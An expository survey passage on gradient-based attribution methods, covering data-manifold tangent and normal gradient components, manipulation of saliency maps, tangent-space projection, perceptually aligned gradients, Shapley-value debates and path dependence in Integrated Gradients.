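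Ordinary training leaves the normal components close to their initial values. When gradient descent fits a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to data on the line x₂ = 2x₁, every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights never move in the normal direction (2, −1). Suppose the correct output is x₁. Training from the weights (0.5, −0.5) ends at (0.8, 0.1), while training from (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (−0.4, 0.7). Both models fit the data perfectly, but increasing x₁ alone raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

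Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, when the data lie on a flat subspace and only the first layer learns. Let D be the number of input features, d the dimension of the subspace, and a the share of hidden units that are active at the input. With standard random starting weights, the normal part of the gradient very probably has a length of at least

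√(a(1 − d/D)/2),

however long the training lasts. If half the units are active and almost all directions are normal, that is about 0.5. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce it. In the linear example, starting from zero gives (0.2, 0.4), which has no normal part.

This problem may be less severe in deeper networks. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) also attributes the response in normal directions to the random starting weights, but found that the Jacobian of a network trained on CIFAR-10 became aligned with the data during training.

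Models disagree in practice even when nobody has manipulated them. On the German Credit dataset, Black and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with matching predictions on 24 datasets. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between models of different types, such as a tree-based and a linear model. Normal gradients can't fully explain this disagreement, because a decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient there is zero.

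### Most directions are normal

A manifold of dimension d in a space of D features has d independent tangent directions at each point and D − d normal ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) gives the same count in terms of constraints, since the features satisfy D − d equations if d hidden variables generate the data. The left-hand side of each equation is zero on the data, like 2x₁ − x₂ in the example, so adding a multiple of it to the model doesn't change any output on the data.

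For images, D − d is nearly as large as D. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, and obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 features, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which has 150,528. On average, a fraction d/D of the squared length of a vector in a random direction lies in the tangent directions. For ImageNet, this is 0.03 per cent at the highest estimate of d. The method gave sensible answers on artificial images whose dimension had a known upper bound, but Pope and colleagues caution that real images might not be samples from a manifold.

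### The extension theorem

Anders and colleagues proved that the freedom in the example also exists for curved manifolds and nonlinear models. Let S be a smooth, closed d-dimensional surface that lies in the D-dimensional input space and does not cross itself. For any smooth function f on S and any smoothly varying choice of a normal vector at each point of S, there is a smooth function F on the whole space that equals f on S and whose gradient at each point of S has the chosen vector as its normal part.

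The proof begins near a single point, with coordinates of which the first d run along S and the rest are zero on S. There, F can be

F = f(x₁, …, x_d) + v_{d+1}x_{d+1} + … + v_D x_D,

where the v's are the chosen normal components and may depend on x₁, …, x_d. The added terms vanish on S, but the derivative with respect to each extra coordinate is the chosen v. The term k(2x₁ − x₂) is the simplest case. To cover the whole surface, the proof blends these local functions using smooth weights that sum to one everywhere. Because the weights sum to one, their derivatives sum to zero, and the blending leaves the gradient on S as intended.

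Suppose someone wants a model that agrees with g on the data but has a particular target attribution. They can match the target's normal components exactly, leaving errors only in the d tangent components. If every component of both attribution maps lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each squared error is at most 1, so the mean squared error over all D components is at most d/D. With the estimates for ImageNet, d/D is less than 0.0003.

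The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on the surface S. Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank whose classifier gives gender, coded as 1 or −1, a weight of 0.9 and income, scaled to run from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1. Tax is again 0.4 times income, so adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes no decision. The gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender seems not to matter. But if one applicant's recorded tax is wrong by 0.001, the score moves by 1, more than gender contributes. Real records contain rounding, deductions and mistakes, so such a large slope across the surface would show up as wrong decisions. The more the data scatter around the surface, the more tightly they limit this slope.

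The bound also depends on scale. Anders and colleagues call the rescaling to ±0.5 a convention because it preserves the relative importance of the features, but it affects how to interpret a small error. For example, if a target has 30 entries of 0.5 and zeros for the other 150,498 ImageNet features, a blank map has a mean squared error of 0.00005 against it, well inside the bound. The bound is informative only if the target's average squared entry is much larger than d/D.

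The limit of 0.5 must also hold for slopes along the manifold, which a limit on each pixel does not guarantee. Suppose images vary only in overall brightness, so d = 1, and g has a gradient of 0.5 at every pixel. Every model that agrees with g on these images must respond to brightness as g does. If the target is −0.5 at every pixel, the mean squared error is at least 1, however many pixels there are.

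### Results on images

Anders and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. They produced networks whose attribution maps showed the number 42 for every input image. The maps' structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The class probabilities differed from the original network's by a mean squared error of about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The results held for the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

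The networks matched the originals less closely on CIFAR-10, where the output error was 0.006 to 0.009 and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points from 92.5 per cent. These networks agree with the originals only approximately, whereas the theorem concerns exact agreement. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports a similar outcome in separate experiments, where the gradients became uninformative but accuracy did not change. The manipulation targeted only the input gradients, but it also made the maps unreadable for SmoothGrad and for GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer.

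### Projecting onto the tangent space

If the data fix only the tangent part of the gradient, one remedy is to keep that part and discard the rest. Anders and colleagues call the result a *tangent-space-projected* explanation. Given perpendicular tangent directions q₁, …, q_d of length one, the projection is

P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + q_d q_dᵀ,

and the explanation is P∇f. On the data line, the only such direction is (1, 2)/√5. Multiplying it by its product with either gradient, 1/√5, gives (0.2, 0.4) for every k.

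| Model | Gradient | Projected gradient | Length of the discarded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.89 |
| fₖ, k = −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.22 |
| fₖ, k = 1,000 | (2001, −1000) | (0.2, 0.4) | 2,237 |

In the bank example, projection gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both classifiers, and the discrimination is visible again.

For images, the tangent directions have to be estimated, and Anders and colleagues used two methods. For digits and clothing, they found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. This works only if the neighbours are small deformations of the image, and in CIFAR-10 they are not. For CIFAR-10, they trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it with a decoder. The decoder's Jacobian describes how the image changes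 with the code, and they used its strongest directions as tangent directions. They prove that this is correct for an autoencoder that rebuilds every image perfectly, but have no proof for real ones. The procedure took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they expected ImageNet to be harder.

After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar and had less noise. A manipulation aimed directly at the projected maps ended up much farther from its target than one aimed at ordinary maps, even when Anders and colleagues gave the target more weight. But projected maps can still be manipulated, and one likely reason is error in the tangent estimate. If the estimated line in the example is off by one degree, the projected gradient of the model with k = 1,000 has a length of about 39 instead of 0.45.

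Integrated Gradients requires another approximation. The projection should change at each point of the path, but most of those points lie off the manifold, so Anders and colleagues used the projection at the input for the whole path. They found that this made the explanations more robust.

Diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model that produces data by removing noise step by step, offer other ways to estimate the directions. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove that at low noise the model's corrections point straight towards the manifold, which reveals the normal directions. *GeoEdit* (2026), designed for image editing, needs no extra training. It slightly perturbs a diffusion model's starting noise, generates an image from each perturbed copy, and takes the main directions in which the images differ.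 How well either estimate would protect attributions is a separate question.

Better estimates would still depend on units, because projection relies on right angles. At the input (1, 2), multiplying the projected gradient by the input gives 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. If x₂ is measured in a unit a hundred times smaller, the line becomes x₂ = 200x₁, and almost all the credit goes to x₂. If the unit is a hundred times larger, almost all the credit goes to x₁. Ordinary gradient times input gives (1, 0) in every case.

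### What projection hides

The model f = x₁ never uses x₂, yet its projected gradient gives x₂ twice the score of x₁. This correctly describes realistic changes, since x₂ rises by two whenever x₁ rises by one, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know what happens if the sensor that measures x₂ breaks. Projection also gives the harmless model f the same explanation as the model with k = 1,000, so an auditor would not learn from it that the second model's output jumps by 10 if x₂ is wrong by 0.01.

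The same dispute exists over Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the output over all possible orders of revealing the features. Computing them requires filling in the features not yet revealed. Filling these in independently creates unrealistic inputs, so the scores depend on behaviour that the data don't determine. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to label images with many black pixels as dogs, which could distort the explanation of a real dog picture. Filling in only realistic values avoids this problem, but x₁ and x₂ would then each get half the credit for f = x₁ on the data line, because either one reveals the other.

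*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that fills in values independently and then ignores combinations outside a chosen realistic region. This region must have some thickness. If it shrinks to the line x₂ = 2x₁, only combinations on that line remain, and the credit is again split in half.

Methods restricted to realistic inputs can also miss real effects. In the time-series experiments, two methods that replace a value with realistic samples correctly gave the first value a score of zero under both models that agree on the data. But they also gave it a score of zero under a third model that used the first value, on data where the two values could vary separately.

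The strongest evidence for keeping the normal part comes from language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) extends the argument of Anders and colleagues from inputs to internal activations. Researchers often look for features in these activations that vary with some behaviour, then change the features to alter the behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that if the average change has a component outside the span of the differences between observed activations, the observations are compatible with a first-order effect of any size or sign. The proof does not require the data to lie on a manifold. The activations have thousands of dimensions, but those of eleven prompts differ in at most ten independent directions. In the paper's tests, nearly all of a typical change lay outside the observed span.

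When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, the gradient of the actual model predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where there was one, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear fit to the observed activations. The gradient did better because it includes the model's slopes outside the span, which the observations could not determine. Those slopes affect the output when an intervention moves the activations outside the span.

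*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) takes the opposite view, that components with no meaningful relationship to the data are not explanations, even if the model responds strongly to them. It adds that lying in the tangent space does not by itself make a vector an explanation, because a random tangent vector also looks structured but has nothing to do with the model.

Whether to use the tangent part or the whole gradient depends on whether the inputs will stay realistic. An applicant who asks which realistic changes would raise their score needs the tangent part, while an engineer who expects faulty sensors or deliberate tampering needs the whole gradient. Anyone who shows a projected map could also give the length of the discarded part, which in the example is 0.89 for f = x₁ and 2,237 for the model with k = 1,000.

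## When do a model's gradients follow the data, and are they then better explanations?

Projection removes the normal part of a gradient after training, but some networks have gradients with a smaller normal part even without projection, and their attribution maps look clearer. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues propose that an attribution is more structured and explanatory the more closely it aligns with the tangent space of the data manifold. A small tangent change turns an image into another realistic image, so people can recognise what has changed, while a normal change usually looks like noise.

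### How much of a gradient is tangent

Testing this requires the tangent space, which nobody knows for real photographs. Bordt and colleagues therefore made a dataset with a known tangent space. They trained a variational autoencoder with ten latent dimensions on handwritten digits, sampled new latent points and decoded each one into a 32 × 32 pixel image. A second network, trained to reproduce the original labels, labelled the new images. Every generated image lies on the decoder's ten-dimensional surface, and the decoder's Jacobian gives the tangent directions.

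Complex images would need a latent space almost as large as the image. For CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retina scans, they instead passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions. The resulting tangent spaces are rougher estimates. The one for retina scans has 6,272 dimensions, so it probably includes directions in which real scans do not vary.

They then trained classifiers on these datasets and measured the tangent fraction ‖PE‖/‖E‖ of each attribution E, where P is the projection onto the tangent space. For a random vector, this fraction is about √(d/D), which is 0.10 for the generated digits. The square of the fraction is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the tangent space.

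| Attribution on generated digits | Tangent fraction | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times input, standard training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

Even after adversarial training, about half of the gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the data manifold. On the other datasets, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also had a larger fraction tangent to the manifold than the plain gradient did. Gradient times input had the highest fraction on digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on handwritten letters and both medical datasets. Part of the advantage of gradient times input on digits probably comes from multiplying by the input, which sets the explanation to zero on the black background, where realistic digits rarely vary.

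Thirty students, most with no experience of machine learning, compared pairs of maps without knowing what the maps were for. When they compared the tangent and normal parts of digit attributions, they called the tangent part more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and the normal part in none. For CIFAR-10, they thought gradient times input highlighted the object better than the gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and worse in 36. The average tangent fraction was 0.43 for gradient times input and 0.27 for the gradient. The students judged only the maps' appearance, because they had no way to tell whether a map explained a prediction.

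### Accurate models with normal gradients

Even a highly accurate model's gradients may not follow the data. On the generated digits, the gradient's tangent fraction started at chance level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall.

Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can make no errors while almost half of its gradients are entirely normal to the data. For example, suppose the data lie on the four sides of a square centred on the origin, and the label is the sign of x₁. The classifier that keeps the two classes farthest from its boundary uses only x₁, so its gradient points along x₁ everywhere. That direction is tangent to the horizontal sides and normal to the vertical ones. The proof uses a similar closed curve along the edges of a high-dimensional cube.

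The square is also a counterexample to the hypothesis. On a vertical side, the gradient correctly identifies the only feature that the classifier uses, which is also the only one that determines the true label. Projecting the gradient onto the side would give zero.

### Robustness off the manifold

Networks trained to withstand small input changes often have *perceptually aligned gradients*, which resemble the object in the image. Researchers have also used the term for a robust network's ability to generate crude images by repeatedly changing an input along the network's gradient. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains both by comparing a model's response to noise on and off the manifold.

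Let x lie on the manifold, and let u be random noise whose components are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Let P⊥ be the projection onto the normal directions, so that P⊥u is the off-manifold part of the noise. The ratio

ρ = E[(f(x + P⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

compares the effect of that part with the effect of all the noise. For small σ, the first-order Taylor expansion gives f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f · u. Its average square is ∇fᵀE[uuᵀ]∇f, which equals σ²‖∇f‖² because E[uuᵀ] = σ²I. For the off-manifold part, ∇f · P⊥u = P⊥∇f · u, so the average square is σ²‖P⊥∇f‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves

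ρ = ‖P⊥∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

in the limit of small noise. The right-hand side is the normal share of the gradient's squared length. Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment are therefore the same quantity.

In the earlier example with data on the line x₂ = 2x₁, the model f = x₁ has ρ = 0.8. The model 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ gives the same outputs on the line but has ρ = 0, because noise perpendicular to the line does not change its output. For larger noise, the result also depends on the manifold's curvature, since a long step perpendicular to a strongly curved surface can land on another part of it.

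Because the two quantities are equal, training for alignment should also produce robustness. *DeepDefense* (2025) applies a simple version of this idea by pushing the gradient of the loss towards the direction of the input, which reduces the effect of small changes at right angles to the input.

### The data manifold and the signal manifold

A *Bayes-optimal* classifier gives the true probability of each class for every input. Srinivas and colleagues prove that its gradient follows only part of the variation in the data. By Bayes' rule, if all classes are equally common,

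∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

Each gradient on the right side of the formula is a direction in which the image becomes more typical of one class. If all these directions are tangent to the data manifold, so is their combination. Unrealistic images, which lie off the manifold, have probability zero, so the formula is defined for them only after noise has spread the data out.

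The formula also removes whatever is irrelevant to the class. Suppose that a dataset shows cats and dogs against backgrounds unrelated to the animal. The background contributes the same vector to every term, and these contributions cancel because the probabilities p(j | x) sum to one. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. The *signal manifold* contains only the variation in the signal. Replacing the sofa behind a cat with an armchair keeps the image on the data manifold but does not move it along the signal manifold.

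The signal depends on the dataset. If most boats in the photographs are on water, the water helps predict the class, so it is part of the signal. With many diverse classes, the whole image may be signal, and then even the optimal classifier's gradient might not single out the object.

The argument also requires the classes to share a manifold. If one class lies along the line x₂ = 0 and the other along x₂ = 1, with the same spread along x₁ and a little noise, the optimal classifier depends only on x₂, so its gradient is perpendicular to both lines. Real images may be closer to this case, since Brown and colleagues found evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds.

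### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

Robust training does not distinguish tangent from normal directions, so it is not obvious why it should align gradients. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the rest of the training objective does distinguish them. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits into a tangent and a normal part:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖P∇f‖² + λ‖P⊥∇f‖².

Reducing the tangent part of the gradient raises the classification loss because it makes realistic images harder for the model to tell apart, while reducing the normal part does not. This reasoning is exact for linear models, where a penalty on squared weights removes the normal part completely. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and test it.

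They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial training. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under tangent and normal perturbations of equal length. All three training methods produced the same sequence.

| Regime | Effect of normal perturbations | Effect of tangent perturbations | Accuracy |
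|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than tangent | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than tangent | Roughly constant | High |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Falling | Falling steeply |

To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each gradient map with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction that would make the image more probable. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares a separate image network's responses to the two pictures. Similarity was highest in the middle regime on both CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures. In another test, they placed a letter A above or below each handwritten digit as a distractor. A standard network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

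A model can enter the middle regime with less alignment than the regime's name suggests. In the 3,072-dimensional input space of CIFAR-10, a random normal perturbation is spread over 2,944 directions and a tangent one over 128. To first order, the two have the same average effect when the tangent part makes up 128/3,072, or 4 per cent, of the gradient's squared length, which is the share expected in a random vector. A gradient therefore only has to exceed that share. The gradients of the standard CIFAR-10 network of Bordt and colleagues did, so either the perturbations in the later study were too large for the first-order formula or the two tangent estimates differ.

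### True to the data or true to the model

The best argument for leaving a model's behaviour off the data manifold out of an attribution is that this behaviour is often an accident of training. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example from biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and give the others no weight. Shapley values computed by filling in missing features realistically spread the credit across the group, and they recovered more of the 40 genes than Shapley values computed by filling in features independently. This matters to a biologist who wants to find those genes, because another equally accurate model might have used different ones.

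The best argument for the other side is that an attribution should describe the model that makes the decision, even if that model is odd. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so changing only that entry in someone's record would never change the prediction. But the realistic Shapley values gave body mass index credit because it correlates with the features the model did use. Sarpong and Commey report an objection by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that such scores confuse association with causation. The credit can still help an auditor, since it may reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers left out.

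Chen and colleagues also tested the two kinds of score on loan data. They set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by independent Shapley values. For a linear score, a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average, so no other ranking could have lowered the predicted risk more.

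A second study of language models, *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026), adds to Guo and colleagues' evidence for keeping the normal part. It studies the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal activation makes a model more likely to produce. The lens uses the Jacobian from one layer to the last, averaged over many inputs. In three language models, much of the lens's explanatory power came from the normal part of this Jacobian, and keeping only the tangent part made the lens substantially worse. One reason is that tangent parts from different inputs partly cancel in the average, so this finding may not apply to the gradient at a single input. Mackey and colleagues also prove a version of the extension theorem for the lens, which supports the objection to keeping the normal part.

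An experiment in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) shows how both sides can interpret the same map. Each image has two blocks, a handwritten digit and a meaningless pattern, in random order. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. Highlighting the pattern is an error when judged against the data, because the pattern contains no information about the class, but it may correctly describe the model. In other images, digits appear where the pattern is, so the network has to be sensitive to strokes there. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

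Training can therefore reduce the disagreement. If a gradient has no normal part, projection leaves it unchanged, so it is true to both the model and the data. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues added a penalty on squared weights in the gene example, the model itself spread its weight over correlated genes, and the independent Shapley values then worked about as well as the realistic ones had. When retraining is impossible, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) shows how to separate the model's own effect from the effect of dependence between features.

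### Clear maps that are not faithful

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, says that a faithful explanation should identify all image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. People cannot tell whether a map does this just by looking at it, and several results show that maps can become clearer without becoming more faithful.

The first comes from how classifiers calculate probabilities. The last step, called *softmax*, depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same function h(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, but it adds ∇h to every score's gradient. Someone could choose h so that the gradient resembles a cat. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the general result, which Srinivas and Fleuret published in 2021. Adversarial training does not rule out such an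 h either, because h leaves the loss unchanged at every input.

This weakens the evidence from perceptual alignment. For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten pre-softmax scores. That sum can change arbitrarily without affecting any probability, so its resemblance to realistic images does not show what the network uses to classify. They found no qualitative difference when they used one class at a time, but a single score's gradient also contains ∇h, which cancels when one class score is subtracted from another.

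A clean map can also reflect the type of adversarial training. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the largest possible change in a linear score w·x is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|). Training against this attack keeps the sum of absolute weights small, which favours a few nonzero weights. If the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to ε instead, the largest effect is ε‖w‖, and training does not favour having few nonzero weights. Among the linear models that equal x₁ on the line x₂ = 2x₁, the first kind of training favours the weights (0, 0.5), which give a cleaner map but are not tangent to the data. The second favours (0.2, 0.4), which are tangent to the data.

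*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a variant of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink, training selects an optimal classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute gradient components against low complexity. In experiments with deeper networks, the gradients became sparser under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but not under attacks that limit the overall length of the change.

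In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured appearance and faithfulness separately. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for clothing images and CIFAR-10 from 1 to 5. They also calculated ROAD, a score that is higher when removing the top-ranked pixels harms the model's predictions more.

| Plain gradient maps | Standard training | Adversarial training |
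|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 |
| ROAD, clothing images | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The ratings rose by about a point, while faithfulness barely changed. Trust rose even though adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. But adversarial training sometimes improves faithfulness. For Integrated Gradients, ROAD improved from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette.

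Changing the attribution method can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues cite tests in which researchers randomised a network's weights or training labels. The plain gradient passed these tests, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients produced much the same maps as before, even though their maps look better. Bordt and colleagues found both of these methods to be more tangent. Both multiply by the input image, so some of the structure in their maps may come from the image instead of the model.

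Aligned gradients also weaken privacy. In a *model inversion* attack, someone uses a model's gradients to reconstruct what its private training data look like. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that models are more vulnerable when their loss gradients align better with the tangent space of the attacker's image generator. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust models generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients used in these attacks.

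## Why do path-based attributions depend on the path and the baseline?

A gradient describes how a network responds near one input, so it misses features whose effect has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. It averages each partial derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

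IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

With a baseline of 0, the derivative in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, so x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

The same idea works along any path γ(t) that leaves the baseline at t = 0 and reaches the input at t = 1. Over a short time dt, feature i moves by γᵢ′(t)dt and changes the output by about ∂f/∂xᵢ times that amount. Adding up these changes gives

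Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt.

Different paths can give different scores because the effect of moving one feature may depend on where the others are at that moment.

### What completeness leaves open

By the chain rule, the contributions of all the features at time t add up to the rate at which the output changes, d/dt f(γ(t)). Integrating both sides and applying the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

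A₁ + … + A_d = f(x) − f(x′).

This property is called completeness. *IG2* (2024) notes that it holds for any path, so it gives no reason to prefer one path to another.

ReLU networks have no gradient at the boundaries between their linear regions, so proving completeness for them takes extra care. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that any continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere would satisfy completeness. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives a counterexample, Cantor's staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The paper proves completeness for functions of limited steepness, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. This condition can fail even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂), which has no gradient anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

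Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. Let f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁. On the straight path, both derivatives equal t, so each feature scores the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. If x₁ changes first, it changes while x₂ is 0, so it scores 0. Then x₂ changes while x₁ is 1, so it scores 1.

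| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Once anticlockwise around the unit square, then x₁, then x₂ | −1 | 2 |

The scores in each row add up to 1. Each further lap around the square would lower x₁'s score by 1 and raise x₂'s score by 1.

### Path dependence comes from interaction

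Lerma and Lucas observe that, in this example, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Green's theorem extends this to any smooth function of two features. For an anticlockwise loop around a region R, the theorem gives

∮ P dx₁ = −∬_R ∂P/∂x₂ dx₁dx₂.

Take two paths with the same ends, one above the other, and let P = ∂f/∂x₁. Going out along the lower path and back along the upper one makes an anticlockwise loop. The integral around it is the score of x₁ on the lower path minus its score on the upper path, so

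A₁(upper) − A₁(lower) = ∬_R ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₁dx₂.

By completeness, the score of x₂ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the triangle between the straight path and the x₁-first path has area 1/2, so each score changes by 1/2, as in the table.

The mixed derivative measures the interaction between two features, meaning how the effect of one changes as the other changes. If f is a sum u(x₁) + v(x₂), the mixed derivative is zero and every path gives the same scores, however nonlinear u and v are. With more than two features, the difference in a feature's score between two paths is a sum of such integrals, one for each other feature. In a ReLU network the mixed derivative is zero inside the tiles, so the interaction comes from jumps in the gradient at the seams between the two paths.

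Path dependence is therefore different from the curvature of level sets. For example, x₁² + x₂² has circular level sets but gives the same scores along every path. Whether features interact also depends on which variables we treat as features. The variables x₁ and x₂ interact in the product x₁x₂, but we can remove the interaction by using s = x₁ + x₂ and r = x₁ − x₂ as the features instead, since the product equals (s² − r²)/4.

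### Averaging over every order

Switching features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time traces a path along the edges of a box. Only feature i changes along its edge, so its integral is the output after the switch minus the output before it. Averaging this difference over all n! orders of n features gives the *baseline Shapley value*. For x₁x₂, the two orders give (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their average is (1/2, 1/2), the same as the result of the straight path.

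Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value often disagree. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) compares them on products such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ = x₂ = t, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 100t¹⁰⁰, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 100/101 and x₂ a score of 1/101. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from 0 to 1.

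Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, but it suits someone who wants to know what happens if a feature is missing, because removing either one makes the output 0. Integrated Gradients better reflects the effect of small changes. Lowering x₁ by 1 per cent cuts the output by 63 per cent, while lowering x₂ by 1 per cent cuts it by 1 per cent. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, where Integrated Gradients credits x₁ alone and the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

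The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and even a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300.

### The case for the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method should have. Besides completeness, they used four:

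- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- *Linearity*: the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- *Implementation invariance*: networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- *Symmetry*: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

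"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and that the straight path is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. Later work corrected both claims.

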